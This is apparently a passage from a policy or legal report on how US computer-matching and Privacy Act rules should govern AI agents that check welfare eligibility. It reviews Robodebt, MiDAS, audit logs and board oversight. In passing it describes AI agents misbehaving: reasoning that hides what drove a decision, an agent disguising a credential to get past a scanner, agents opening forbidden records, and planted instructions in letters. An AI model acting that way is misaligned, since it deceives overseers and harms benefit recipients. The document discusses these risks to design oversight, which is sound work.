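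A board can grant a waiver only if the information is limited to the person's identity and the amount of benefits the source agency pays her under a federal program. The board must also have a "high degree of confidence" that the information is accurate. The recipient agency's board makes the decision, or the source agency's board does if a state receives the data.

OMB's clearest example is an annual cost-of-living increase. If Social Security tells a state that a recipient's benefit has gone up by the same 5 percent as everyone else's, the state has little to investigate. OMB would also allow a waiver for the military's lists of who served in the reserves, which the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to decide on education benefits. That example seems to stretch the statute, since reserve service is neither someone's identity nor a benefit amount.

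The wage-check agency could not get a waiver because wages are not benefits. OMB also specifically excludes earned income because it is less precise and differs for each person. The Department of Health and Human Services takes a similar view of its own wage data. In an agreement that Ortiz quotes, the department has state unemployment agencies acknowledge that its directory of new hires is "not conclusive evidence" of where someone lives or works.

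OMB suggested that boards look at audits, past error rates and the age of the data. In its example, a file might be 99 percent accurate within a week of receipt, 95 percent within two weeks and 85 percent within three. OMB never published a final version of this guidance, according to Ortiz, but the Justice Department still points agencies to the proposal.

### How many of the flagged people are innocent

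Suppose 2 percent of the 100,000 recipients in the wage-check example have unreported wages. The match finds 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 3 percent of everyone else. These rates are invented, but they describe a fairly good match.

```
Correct hits:     100,000 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 1,900
False hits:       100,000 × 0.98 × 0.03 = 2,940
Total flagged:    1,900 + 2,940         = 4,840
Share innocent:   2,940 / 4,840         = 61%
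```

Most of the flagged people have done nothing wrong, even though the match wrongly flags only 3 percent of innocent recipients. Innocent recipients outnumber people with unreported wages by 49 to 1, so that 3 percent is a larger group than the people the match flags correctly.

At these rates, officials would confirm about 39 percent of the flagged cases, so the program would also fail the test in the wage-check policy, which calls for a review if they confirm fewer than half.

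A second check helps only if it corrects the false hits. The table below compares two kinds of check and assumes all 1,900 correct hits pass both.

| Second check | False hits it repeats | Innocent people still flagged | Share of remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2,940 | 61% |
| Reading the same wage file again | 80% | 2,352 | 55% |
| Outside evidence, such as the employer's pay records | 5% | 147 | 7% |

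Reading the file again catches few errors because most of them are in the recorded data itself. If an employer reported wages under the wrong Social Security number, the file will show the same wrong number on a second reading.

Let *q* be the chance that the second check wrongly flags a randomly chosen innocent recipient, and *r* the chance that it wrongly flags an innocent recipient whom the match has already flagged. The two checks' errors are independent if *r* = *q*. If the second check also had a 3 percent error rate and its errors were independent of the first's, it would repeat only 3 percent of the 2,940 false hits, or about 88. A repeat rate of 80 percent means that the two checks make largely the same mistakes.

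A check that is independent in this sense must also be accurate. A coin toss is independent of the wage file, but if the agency used one to decide which hits to keep, 61 percent of the remaining people would still be innocent on average. That is why it matters that the statute names the facts an agency must confirm. For the wage check, independent verification should therefore mean confirming the amount, the person and the period from evidence that does not share the wage file's likely errors.

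A better agent could produce fewer false hits, but to leave only 147 innocent people flagged without a second check against outside evidence, its error rate among innocent recipients would have to fall from 3 percent to 0.15 percent. A stronger model might stop misreading blank fields or confusing two people with similar names, but it cannot detect that an employer typed the wrong number unless something else in the data reveals the error.

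The assumption that every correct hit will be confirmed is optimistic, because some employers will have closed or will not reply. If the agency could not confirm 10% of the correct hits, 190 people with unreported wages would keep their full benefits, because the Act bars an agency from acting on a hit it cannot verify.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a large program without this kind of check, which became known as Robodebt. The program compared the yearly income employers reported to the tax office with the income people declared every two weeks to Centrelink, the welfare agency. If the figures differed, Centrelink asked the person to explain. If the person did not respond or could not find their old payslips, the software spread their yearly income evenly across the two-week periods and calculated a debt.

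Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 of income to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She would appear to have hidden wages the whole time she was on benefits, although both the tax office's figure and her own declarations were correct.

Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff could ask employers for pay records when a case was unclear. Robodebt largely dropped that step and left people to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier. A 2017 Commonwealth Ombudsman investigation found that the early letters did not clearly explain how the averaging worked and omitted the number of the dedicated helpline.

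In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt calculated this way for Deanna Amato, a recipient, was invalid because averaged income could not establish that she owed anything. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

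A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

### MiDAS

Michigan made much the same mistake with unemployment insurance. In October 2013 the state introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared employers' quarterly wage reports with what people had declared when they claimed benefits. As the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described it in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019), the software spread a person's earnings for the quarter across all of its weeks and treated it as fraud if she had declared no income for one of them.

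The agency then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave her ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If she did not answer in time, the software issued a finding of fraud against her. She then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

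The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The software alone had made about 40,000 of them, and 85 percent were wrong. Staff had some part in about 22,600 others, of which 44 percent were wrong. In total, roughly 44,000 findings of fraud were false.

The Sixth Circuit allowed claimants to sue agency officials for violating their constitutional right to due process. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could also seek damages from the state. The state settled that case for $20 million.

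Robodebt and MiDAS both relied on guesses about when a person actually had the income, one of the facts that section 552a(p) requires an agency to confirm. They also treated no response as confirmation. Under the American statute, verification and the end of the response period are separate conditions, so an agency that receives no response must still verify the match.

But the Act probably would not have helped people in Michigan, because the state was comparing two of its own files.

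Neither system used a language model. Officials had chosen the averaging rule, and investigators could find it. An AI agent could adopt the same rule without anyone choosing it. The wage file in the wage-check example lists wages by month, but the federal directory of new hires holds them by quarter. An agent that needed a figure for March and had only a quarterly total might divide the total by three, and it might do this for some recipients but not others. The agency should therefore prohibit estimated periods in the gateway's rules, or at least have the agent mark every figure it calculated.

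### A second model

The easiest way to check an agent's findings is to have another model review them. If the second model sees only the same records, it can catch the first one's mistakes in arithmetic or reading, but it cannot correct errors in the wage file. This kind of review is closer to the table's second row than to its third.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

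The 60 percent figure counts only cases in which both models were wrong, so it is not the repeat rate *r*. The test questions were also very different from wage records. The figure is still a good reason not to assume that a reviewer from another vendor makes the check independent. The finding about accurate models suggests that newer models will not necessarily solve the problem.

A second model would be much more useful if it had different evidence. It could request the pay record from the employer and compare it with the wage file. The pay record would make the check independent. An official could then confirm the result quickly, which would also meet the House committee's concern about human involvement.

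### A second database

Another database can be independent for one kind of error and not for another. According to the Social Security Administration's *SSI spotlight on the Payroll Information Exchange (PIE)* (2025), the credit bureau Equifax sends the agency wage and employment information each month for people who have authorized it and whose employers use Equifax's services.

Monthly payroll data could correct a mistake about timing in a quarterly wage file, for instance by showing that a man earned all of his quarterly wages in January. It is less likely to correct a mistake about identity. If someone gave an employer a stolen Social Security number, the employer would probably use it both in its payroll and in its reports to the government. Both databases would then show that the victim had been working, because both got their information from that employer.

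An agency should therefore check how each database got the fact the agency needs to confirm. When identity is disputed, the employer's hiring documents or the recipient's own statement would be better evidence than another wage file.

The Equifax arrangement could also lead the wage-check agent to flag people wrongly. People whose wages reach Social Security this way do not have to report monthly changes from participating employers. If the agent compared their declarations with a wage file, it could flag them for failing to report wages that the agency had told them they need not report. A second database would confirm the wages, even though the recipients had done nothing wrong.

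### A hurried official

Will quotes Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department official, as calling a human in the loop "untenable" in October. Rojas was speaking about AI tools in general, not about cutting benefits, but the wage check shows how much staff time reviewing benefit cuts could take.

An official who spent half an hour on each of the 4,840 hits would need 2,420 hours. If an agency ran the check every month and got as many new hits each time, it would need about 14 people working on them full-time. At three minutes a hit, one person could do most of the work, but would barely have time to read the agent's summary and would not have time to call an employer.

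An official in that position may simply accept what the software recommends, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers got about 80 percent right when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 percent to about 45 percent.

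However, officials may not trust software more than they trust each other. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because an official who defers to an agent as much as to a colleague still isn't checking the advice of either.

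Michigan's figures suggest the same. When staff took part, 44 percent of fraud findings were still wrong, compared with 85 percent when they did not, although some of that difference may be because staff handled different kinds of cases.

An official who only reads the agent's summary and clicks "confirm" has investigated nothing, so the agency has not met the statute's requirement for independent verification. In a simple case, even a hurried official may be able to verify the information in a few minutes by comparing an employer's pay record with the person's declaration.

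The agency could make this workload manageable by having software first request pay records for all 4,840 people and drop the cases that those records clear. At the table's rates, officials would then have 2,047 cases to decide, which at half an hour each would take about six people a month instead of 14. They should see the pay record and the declaration before the agent's conclusion, so that the conclusion does not influence how they read the evidence.

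The agency could also ignore small differences in income or run the check less often. If it still had too few staff, it would have to take no action on some hits, because section 552a(p) has no exception for staff shortages. The tools that Rojas wants could find the hits and gather the evidence, but they should not decide to cut someone's benefit.

### The three kinds of notice

The notice of findings is easy to confuse with two others that agencies give before anyone runs a match.

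| Notice | When the agency gives it | What a recipient can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| On the application form, and periodically afterwards | Before a match | That the agency may check her information by matching |
| In the Federal Register | At least 30 days before the program starts | Which agencies and records are involved, and why |
| Notice of findings | Before adverse action | What the agency found about her and how to contest it |

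Ortiz explains that OMB prefers direct notice, such as a statement on the application form. OMB advises agencies to repeat the notice when someone renews an application, or at least while the match is authorized, and to send it with the benefit. It treats publication in the Federal Register as "constructive" notice, which can be enough alone when an agency cannot reach people directly, for example because the purpose of the match is to find them.

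The Federal Register's *Privacy Act of 1974; Matching Program* (2024) is a typical example of constructive notice. A disability recipient who found it would learn that Social Security can query the directory of new hires online and receives quarterly wage data from it in batches, but not whether anyone had looked her up. As Ortiz points out, this kind of notice assumes that the public knows about the Federal Register and reads it.

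Neither of the earlier notices can replace the notice of findings. A recipient might have signed a form about matching five years ago and still not know that an employer has since reported wages under her number.

The statute does not state whether the agency must finish verifying before it sends the findings. It could mail them first and investigate during the 30 days, which would be faster, and some people would settle the matter by replying with payslips. But in the wage-check example, 2,940 innocent people would receive a letter suggesting that they had hidden income, and an agency under pressure could come to rely on their replies instead of investigating. It seems better to verify first and send the letter only to people whose benefits the agency expects to cut.

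### What the notice should contain when an agent found the match

The statute requires a "statement of its findings", which an agency could interpret as allowing a single vague sentence. OMB's stricter proposed guidance would have agencies disclose the information suggesting that someone is ineligible, "not merely the fact that they have information", so that the person can understand and explain the discrepancy.

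For the wage check, an adequate notice might read as follows. The details are invented.

> A federal wage file shows that Lakeside Cleaning paid $640 under your Social Security number in March 2027. You declared no wages for March. On 4 May, Lakeside's payroll office confirmed the amount and told us that it paid you on 19 March. If this is correct, we will reduce your benefit by $210 a month from July. If you did not work there, did not receive this money or received it in another month, you have until 10 June to tell us. You can call, write or come to our office, and you do not need a payslip.

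The letter gives her each fact she might dispute and explains how the agency verified it. A notice that "our records indicate possible unreported income" would leave her guessing which employer or month the agency meant.

The wage-check policy does not allow a notice like this, because its list of permitted fields leaves out the employer's name. The omission protects privacy, since a payer's name can reveal that someone was on sick leave. But without the name, an official cannot ask the employer for records and the recipient cannot tell whether the wages are hers. The agency could solve this by releasing the employer's name to the official only after the match flags someone, and never to the agent.

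The agency should take as much care in delivering the notice as in wording it. The 30 days start when the agency mails the notice or otherwise provides it, so they can run out before someone who has moved sees it. MiDAS's unread questionnaires show why an agency shouldn't post a notice to an online account and assume that the person has read it. If mail comes back or nobody has opened the account, the agency should try another way of reaching the person before it starts counting the 30 days.

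Section 552a(p) does not require the agency to tell the affected person that an AI agent found the match. Disclosing this would be fair, but she needs the underlying records more, because she cannot contest a discrepancy if she knows only that an AI system identified it.

### Whether the agent's reasoning explains the finding

If an agency has the agent write the notice, the agent can explain clearly why it flagged someone, but that explanation may not be what actually led to the flag. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to follow the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

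Both models are old by late 2026 standards, so the exact rates matter little now. But an agency has no reason to assume the problem is gone, particularly after OpenAI shelved a newer model partly because it was worse than its predecessor at reporting what it had done. An agent could flag a woman partly because of her surname or neighborhood and write an explanation that mentions only her wages.

In a simple wage case, the agency can avoid relying on the agent's explanation of its reasoning. A program can fill in the notice from the wage file, the declaration and the employer's reply. If an official can reach the same finding from those documents alone, the finding does not depend on whether the agent's explanation is accurate. The explanation's accuracy could still matter for fairness, because an agent that looks harder at some neighborhoods will find more unreported wages there, even if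 every notice is correct.

Some findings depend on a judgment by the agent. For example, it might decide that records under two surnames belong to the same woman because the addresses match. The notice should then state, as a separate finding, that the agency believes the wages under the other name are hers, and explain why. Otherwise a woman who shares an address with her sister could not know that she needs to explain who lives there.

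The agent's written reasoning is not reliable enough to show that a finding is strong, but it is still worth keeping because it can reveal a weakness if someone contests the finding. If the agent wrote that the two women were "probably" the same person, the recipient would want to know that the agency had acted on a guess.

### Contesting the finding

The 1990 amendment lets a program set a response period shorter than 30 days. OMB proposed that agencies do this only if people still get meaningful notice and enough time to reply. Ten days might be reasonable for a question about last month's job, but it would be far too short for someone who has to get pay records from a former employer, as many Australians had to.

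Section 552a(p) guarantees the chance to contest findings, but it does not specify who must consider the reply, or how. A benefit program's own rules often provide for a hearing. Where they do not, an agency could have the same AI agent read the reply and decide whether it changes anything, but the agent might repeat whatever mistake led it to flag the person. The reply should go to an official who has not already approved the finding and has the power to reverse it.

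A successful challenge can also help people who never replied. If one recipient proves that Lakeside Cleaning reported wages under the wrong numbers, the agency can have the agent find everyone else it flagged because of Lakeside's reports and pause their cases. In the 1980s, staff would have had to search for those cases by hand.

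## Data integrity boards, audit records and remedies

After a successful challenge, an agency can pause similar cases only if someone notices that the errors have a common cause. The Computer Matching Act makes each agency's data integrity board responsible for overseeing whole matching programs. The wider Privacy Act requires agencies to record who received which data and sets penalties for breaking the rules.

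### Who sits on a board and what it does

Section 552a(u) of the U.S. Code requires every agency that takes part in a matching program to have a board of senior officials chosen by the agency head. The board must include the inspector general, if the agency has one, and any senior official responsible for carrying out the Privacy Act. The inspector general cannot chair the board.

The Treasury Department's *Annual Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Report* for 2025 lists nine members and a secretary on the department's data integrity board. A privacy official chairs the board, and the others include two deputy inspectors general, a lawyer and the chief privacy officers of two bureaus. One member comes from the chief information officer's office. According to Ortiz, Homeland Security's board in 2020 included officials from the department's immigration and disaster-relief agencies. People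 whose offices want the data may therefore help decide whether to approve a match. The Act does not require a member from outside the government.

If the source and recipient agencies are both federal, the boards of both must approve a matching program. Each year a board must review the programs its agency took part in, check that they followed the law and the agreements, and decide whether recurring programs are still justified. It then reports to the head of the agency and to OMB, and must give the public a copy on request. The report must list any agreements the board disapproved and any alleged or identified violations. OMB suggests that less senior staff can do much of this work, but not approve agreements.

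If a board refuses an agreement, either agency can appeal to OMB's director, who can overrule the board if the program is lawful, likely to be cost-effective and in the public interest. The Act provides no appeal against an approval, so a recipient who objects to a match cannot ask OMB to stop it.

### The boards' record

In 2025 Treasury's board approved 2 new agreements, 56 renewals and 4 re-establishments. It disapproved none, granted every extension agencies requested, and reported no violations. These figures leave out matches involving the department's inspectors general, who are exempt from the Act.

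The board probably made fewer separate decisions than the totals suggest. One IRS program supplies tax data to 52 federal and state agencies, and the IRS needs an agreement with each. Most of the 56 renewals could therefore be near-copies of one document.

Treasury also terminated one agreement. The Department of Veterans Affairs had wanted it to cover possible uses of Do Not Pay that an existing agreement left out, but did not use it in nearly three years and then asked to let it expire. An annual review should have caught this much earlier, because an unused match is hard to justify.

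Other boards report much the same. Treasury's board approved five renewals in 2024 and refused nothing, according to the Treasury Department. The Department of Labor's *CY 2025 CMA Annual Report* lists no disapprovals or violations, and neither does the Department of Defense's *Biennial Computer Matching Activity Report* for 2014 and 2015. Board membership can also change quickly. OPM's *Annual Report on Computer Matching Programs CY2024* names five officials who served for only part of 2024.

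The pattern goes back to the first boards. GAO's 1993 review found that the new boards had not refused any proposed match or cancelled an existing one, and found no evidence that they used privacy requirements to decide what to approve. GAO identified 447 agreements and examined 277 in depth, according to its abstract. Clarke and Dixon (1994) reported the findings in an Australian privacy journal under a headline that called the matching controls "largely ignored".

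In its 2014 review of seven agencies, GAO found that boards had approved all 82 agreements then in place. This figure does not measure how often boards reject agreements, because an agreement needs board approval to take effect. GAO also found that only Veterans Affairs could show that its board had carried out an annual review and reported on it. The Agriculture Department sent OMB no report from 2000 until 2013, and Labor officials did not know where at OMB to send theirs. OMB's staff gave no sign of knowing which reports were missing.

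### Why boards refuse so little

One explanation is that boards approve whatever reaches them. The Department of Agriculture's board approved an agreement whose cost-benefit analysis contained no estimate of costs or benefits, although the Act requires an analysis showing that a program is likely to be cost-effective.

The other explanation is that agencies drop weak proposals before a board sees them. The two agencies first negotiate which data to match and how to transfer it, and then lawyers and privacy staff at both agencies review the draft. An Education official told GAO that a new agreement usually takes nine or ten months. Homeland Security officials said they avoided seeking agreements because the reviews were so demanding and approvals lasted such a short time. Staff in four inspector general offices were also reluctant to seek them.

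This shows that some proposals never reach a board, but not that they are the weak ones. Officials complained about delay, which can stop a good match as easily as a bad one. The best reading is probably that negotiators and lawyers do most of the checking and boards add little. The annual reports cannot confirm this, because boards have to list only formal disapprovals. Listing returned drafts and withdrawn proposals as well would make the two explanations much easier to distinguish.

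If a department gives an AI agent access to a database it has already merged, there is no other agency to negotiate with and possibly no matching agreement for a data integrity board to approve. The Act still lets a board review and report on matching that falls outside the definition of a matching program. Boards could use that power to examine agents now, but they are not required to.

### What a board would need to review an agent

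For a traditional match, a board can read the agreement and see which fields the computer will compare. An agent chooses its own queries, so the board would also need evidence of how it behaves:

- **The permitted class of queries.** The board should approve the same rules that the gateway enforces, including the conditions for opening each file. If it sees only a summary, the actual settings might be broader.
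- **Test results.** The agency could run the agent on an earlier month's records and add difficult cases, such as a letter with planted instructions. The results should separate the forbidden queries the agent attempted from those that returned data.
- **A sample of real runs.** Reviewers should see the instructions staff gave, the queries the agent wrote and what it did after the gateway refused one.
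- **A rule for suspension.** The board should decide in advance what stops the agent and who can restart it.

Testing before approval has a precedent. The inspector general's office at Veterans Affairs relied on the exemption for statistical matching to try a match on a small subset of data. It sought an agreement only after this pilot showed that a full match was worthwhile.

Sample size limits what reviewers can learn. Suppose they choose 300 of the month's 100,000 wage-check cases at random and find no improper queries. If a proportion *p* of all cases contained one, the chance of a clean sample would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so the month could still include nearly 1,000 improper cases. A clean sample of 3,000 would reduce that number to about 100.

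Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare misuse. If a supervisor looks up her ex-husband's wages once, a sample of 300 has a 0.3 percent chance of including his case. Reviewers should also look at every run in which staff named a particular person, and at cases where the gateway refused a request.

The suspension rule should mostly apply when the controls fail. If the agent requests hospital dates and the gateway refuses, the control has worked, and suspending the agent every time would make it useless. But the gateway should revoke the agent's credentials at once if a query returns data outside the policy, if the vendor changes the model without approval, or if the log stops recording. A wage check can usually wait a few days while someone investigates.

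An annual review is too slow because the agent would have made 1.2 million wage lookups by then. Building on OMB's advice on delegation, the board could have staff review samples every month and suspend the agent if necessary. The board would still decide whether to approve the agent and whether to let it restart after a serious failure.

### How this compares with federal AI policy

OMB's April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, requires some of the same things. Agencies must have a chief AI officer, and larger ones must also have an AI governance board. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or access to important services. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. If a system does not meet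 these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The wage-check agent should probably count as high-impact, though an agency could argue that it bases benefit cuts on the official's verification rather than the agent's output. Separately, the E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to conduct a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys a system that will handle personal information.

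These duties could supply the tests and monitoring that the matching rules lack. But an AI governance board examines its own agency's systems, and the agency that holds the wage file has no seat on it. The data integrity boards represent both agencies, but no rule requires them to see the AI tests. Making the test results part of the matching agreement would be a simple improvement, letting the source agency refuse to share data with an agent that did badly on them.

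### The accounting of disclosures

Section 552a(c) of the Privacy Act requires an agency to record the date, nature and purpose of each disclosure, and the recipient's name and address. The agency must keep this accounting for at least five years or the life of the record, whichever is longer. A person can ask to see the accounting for her own record, but the agency does not have to reveal disclosures made at the written request of a law enforcement agency.

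The accounting also helps with corrections. If a woman gets a mistake in her wage record corrected, the agency must tell everyone to whom it made an accounted disclosure of that record. An agent that had saved the old figure would also need the correction, or it might flag her again.

OMB's 1975 guidelines do not require a note on every individual record, provided that the agency can reconstruct the information. For a tape match, one entry and a copy of the list of names could be enough. An agent's log could contain much more detail:

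| | Accounting of disclosures | A good agent log |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date of the disclosure | Time of each query |
| Data | Nature of the disclosure | Query text and which records it returned |
| Purpose | Purpose of the disclosure | Purpose code and the instruction from staff |
| Recipient | Name and address of the person or agency | Official who set the task, and the model version |
| Use within the agency | Not required if staff needed the record for their duties | Recorded in the same way |
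| Failed attempts | Not covered | Recorded with the reason for refusal |

The exception for use within the agency leaves a large gap. If a department's own AI agent searched its health claims on behalf of staff who needed them, the department would not have to account for the search. A patient who asked who had seen her record might learn about a disclosure to another agency, but not about this search.

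She might be able to see the agent's log itself. If the agency retrieves log entries by her Social Security number, the log probably meets the definition of a system of records. The agency would then have to publish a notice describing the log and, unless an exemption applied, let her see the entries about her. If staff retrieved entries only by date or task number, she would have no right to see them, even though the log contained the same information.

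### What a log can prove

A complete log can show which query ran, when, with whose credentials, and which records it returned. It can also show that the agent did not open the health-claims file, but only if every route to that file passes through the logging system. OPM's login records did not meet that condition.

A log is much weaker evidence of purpose. Tschantz and colleagues argue that an auditor can sometimes rule out a permitted purpose but can hardly ever prove one. The log of the supervisor's lookup would contain a valid purpose code, her instruction and an ordinary wage query, but it would not show that the recipient is her ex-husband.

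Someone with administrative access, like most of the DOGE staff at OPM, might also be able to change or erase the log. The source agency can help protect against this by keeping its own log of every query it answers. An auditor can then compare the two logs. A query that appears only in the source agency's log would suggest that someone deleted an entry or bypassed the gateway.

An agency can also protect the log by linking its entries. Software calculates a short code from each entry and the code before it, so altering an old entry changes every later code. If an outside auditor regularly receives the latest code, the agency cannot rewrite earlier entries undetected. Linking does not help if the agent's query never entered the log.

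### GAO's attempt to audit DOGE's access

Audit logs are useful only if auditors can see them. From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO tried to find out what DOGE teams could reach at six agencies and whether they followed the security rules. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports that four of the agencies acknowledged access to more than 23 systems, some containing personal data. But they did not give GAO enough information to establish the extent of that access, including whether team members had permission to view personal information or change data.

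The Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs did not respond to GAO's requests for information about access or controls. The others gave partial answers. The Education Department supplied signed rules of behavior for five of its six team members but did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau showed that six people had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training, but gave no evidence that the rest had completed theirs.

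Three of the agencies that withheld records from GAO cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026). The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO lacked authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority. GAO replied that it had a statutory right to the records and had routinely obtained and protected similar information.

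The missing records do not prove that anyone misused data. Two GAO reports from April 2026 show what an audit can establish when the evidence is available. At the Treasury's payments bureau, GAO found that incomplete controls had led to a DOGE team member failing to secure information properly. By September, the bureau had not carried out any of GAO's six recommendations. An audit also benefits an agency that has done nothing wrong. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had used any of the personnel systems it examined between April and July 2025.

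Every matching agreement must give GAO a right of access, which is useful, but GAO thought it already had a right to the DOGE records. GAO can sue an agency for records, a power Congress reaffirmed in 2017, but it rarely does. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for records from Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force.

The agencies could give GAO access to an AI agent's log before the agent's first query. The source agency could refuse to activate the agent's credentials until GAO's read-only account worked, and the gateway could stop answering queries if the log stopped reaching that account. GAO would no longer have to request each record from officials who might refuse. An administration could still close the account, but it would also have to shut down the agent or visibly change the rules. The drawback is that GAO would hold another sensitive collection of data.

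### Stopping the data

Section 552a(q) requires a source agency to stop supplying records to a recipient that appears to be breaking the rules. This duty applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it holds even if another statute allows the exchange. The source agency also cannot renew an agreement if it has reason to doubt the recipient's certificate of compliance.

This is the easiest sanction to apply to an agent, because the source agency can revoke a credential immediately and does not have to prove that anyone intended to break the rules. But it must first learn about the problem. The agency that holds the wage file can see strange queries, but it needs evidence from the recipient agency's case system to learn that a caseworker cut someone's benefits without checking the match.

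A source agency may also have little reason to look for violations, because it might want data from the same recipient next year or its own leaders might support the match. When a board reports no violations year after year, the agencies it oversees may be very careful, or the board may be learning very little about what happens to the data.

### Suing for money

A person can sue the agency under section 552a(g) if it breaks the Act in a way that harms her, or if the agency makes a decision against her because of an inaccurate record. She generally has two years to sue. To win damages, she must show that the agency "acted in a manner which was intentional or willful". If she succeeds, she receives her actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000, plus costs and reasonable attorney fees.

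The Supreme Court has made the Privacy Act's damages remedy harder to use. In Doe v. Chao (2004), it held that a person must prove some actual damages to get even the $1,000 minimum. FAA v. Cooper (2012) arose from a computer match of two agencies' files, which compared about 45,000 pilots in northern California with Social Security's disability records. Stanmore Cooper, one of the pilots, had told Social Security that he had HIV but had concealed it from the aviation authorities. He sued for emotional distress over the disclosure. The Court ruled against him 5 to 3 because "actual damages" under the Act do not include mental or emotional harm.

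If an agent opened a woman's hospital dates, she could therefore find the intrusion very distressing and still be entitled to no damages. If the agency wrongly cut her benefit by $210 a month, she would have a financial loss to prove. The Act's civil damages protect people much better against wrongful benefit cuts than against unnecessary searches.

### Who acted willfully when an agent chose the query

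In Albright v. United States (1984), the D.C. Circuit described the required level of fault as somewhat greater than gross negligence. Courts do not require proof that an agency intended to break the law. An agency meets the standard if it acts without grounds for believing its conduct lawful, or by "flagrantly disregarding" people's rights under the Act.

The test under the Act is how the agency acted, so a court need not decide whether a language model can have intentions. A model that disguises a credential to get past a scanner may appear to act deliberately, but a court would probably still look for a person whose conduct it could attribute to the agency. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a related question in Quoine v. B2C2 (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that computer programs made at absurd prices. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs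 could only follow the rules they contained. Nobody writes an AI agent's individual queries, so it is more useful to ask what officials knew when they gave the agent access and kept it running.

Suppose the agent opens a woman's hospital records during a wage check. If an official told it to, knowing that the agreement excluded those records, the case for willfulness is strong. It is also fairly strong if the agency deployed the agent with the same credentials even though tests had shown it opening hospital records. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit let people whose personnel files hackers had stolen from OPM sue under the Privacy Act, partly because they had plausibly alleged that the agency ignored years of warnings from its inspector general.

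If the agency tested the agent, restricted its credentials and responded to warnings, but the agent found a route nobody had anticipated, the agency was probably careless at most. The woman would then have no claim for damages, even if the error cost her money. She also could not sue the vendor under the Act, because the Act's civil remedy is against the agency.

The criminal penalties are narrower still. Section 552a(i) creates three misdemeanors, each with a maximum fine of $5,000, and prosecutions are rare:

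- An employee willfully discloses protected records, knowing that the law prohibits disclosing that specific material.
- An employee willfully maintains a system of records without publishing the required notice.
- Any person knowingly and willfully requests or obtains someone's record from an agency under false pretenses.

A supervisor who has an AI agent look up her ex-husband's wages and labels the request a benefits check could well be guilty of obtaining a record under false pretenses. An official who gives an honest instruction, and does not know that the agent will make a prohibited disclosure, has not committed any of these crimes. The agent has not committed them either, because it is neither an employee nor a person.

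The willfulness standard could discourage agencies from testing their AI agents. A report that an agent opened forbidden files in 3 percent of trials would be strong evidence against an agency that deployed it unchanged, while an agency that ran no trials could plead ignorance. Courts should find that plea less convincing as agents' failures become better known and OMB's rules require tests, but they might still accept it. Congress could remove the incentive by making agencies liable for actual losses caused by an agent they had not tested or whose queries they had not logged, whether or not anyone acted willfully.

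## Whether the matching rules cost more than they protect

Many officials already find the computer-matching law too burdensome, and making agencies liable for AI agents they had not tested would add to that burden. Other critics say the law's existing duties protect hardly anyone. Both complaints could be right, because a procedure can take months and still leave the match unchanged.

### The argument about delay

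Officials who find the rules too heavy could argue as follows:

1. The federal government pays out vast sums by mistake.
2. Agencies would avoid many of these mistakes if they checked other agencies' data before paying.
3. Other laws already let them use that data, so a matching agreement only adds procedure.
4. The procedure takes most of a year, and the wrong payments continue in the meantime.
5. Verification and notice are what protect people from errors, and agencies can provide both without an agreement.
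6. So agencies should keep verification and notice but drop the agreement.

President Trump issued two executive orders in March 2025 that follow much of this reasoning. Order 14243, on "information silos", directed agency heads to give designated officials, as far as the law allows, "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" to look for waste, fraud and abuse. Order 14249, issued five days later, directed agencies to add a routine use for sending records to the Treasury, and directed the Treasury secretary to waive matching agreements for Do Not Pay.

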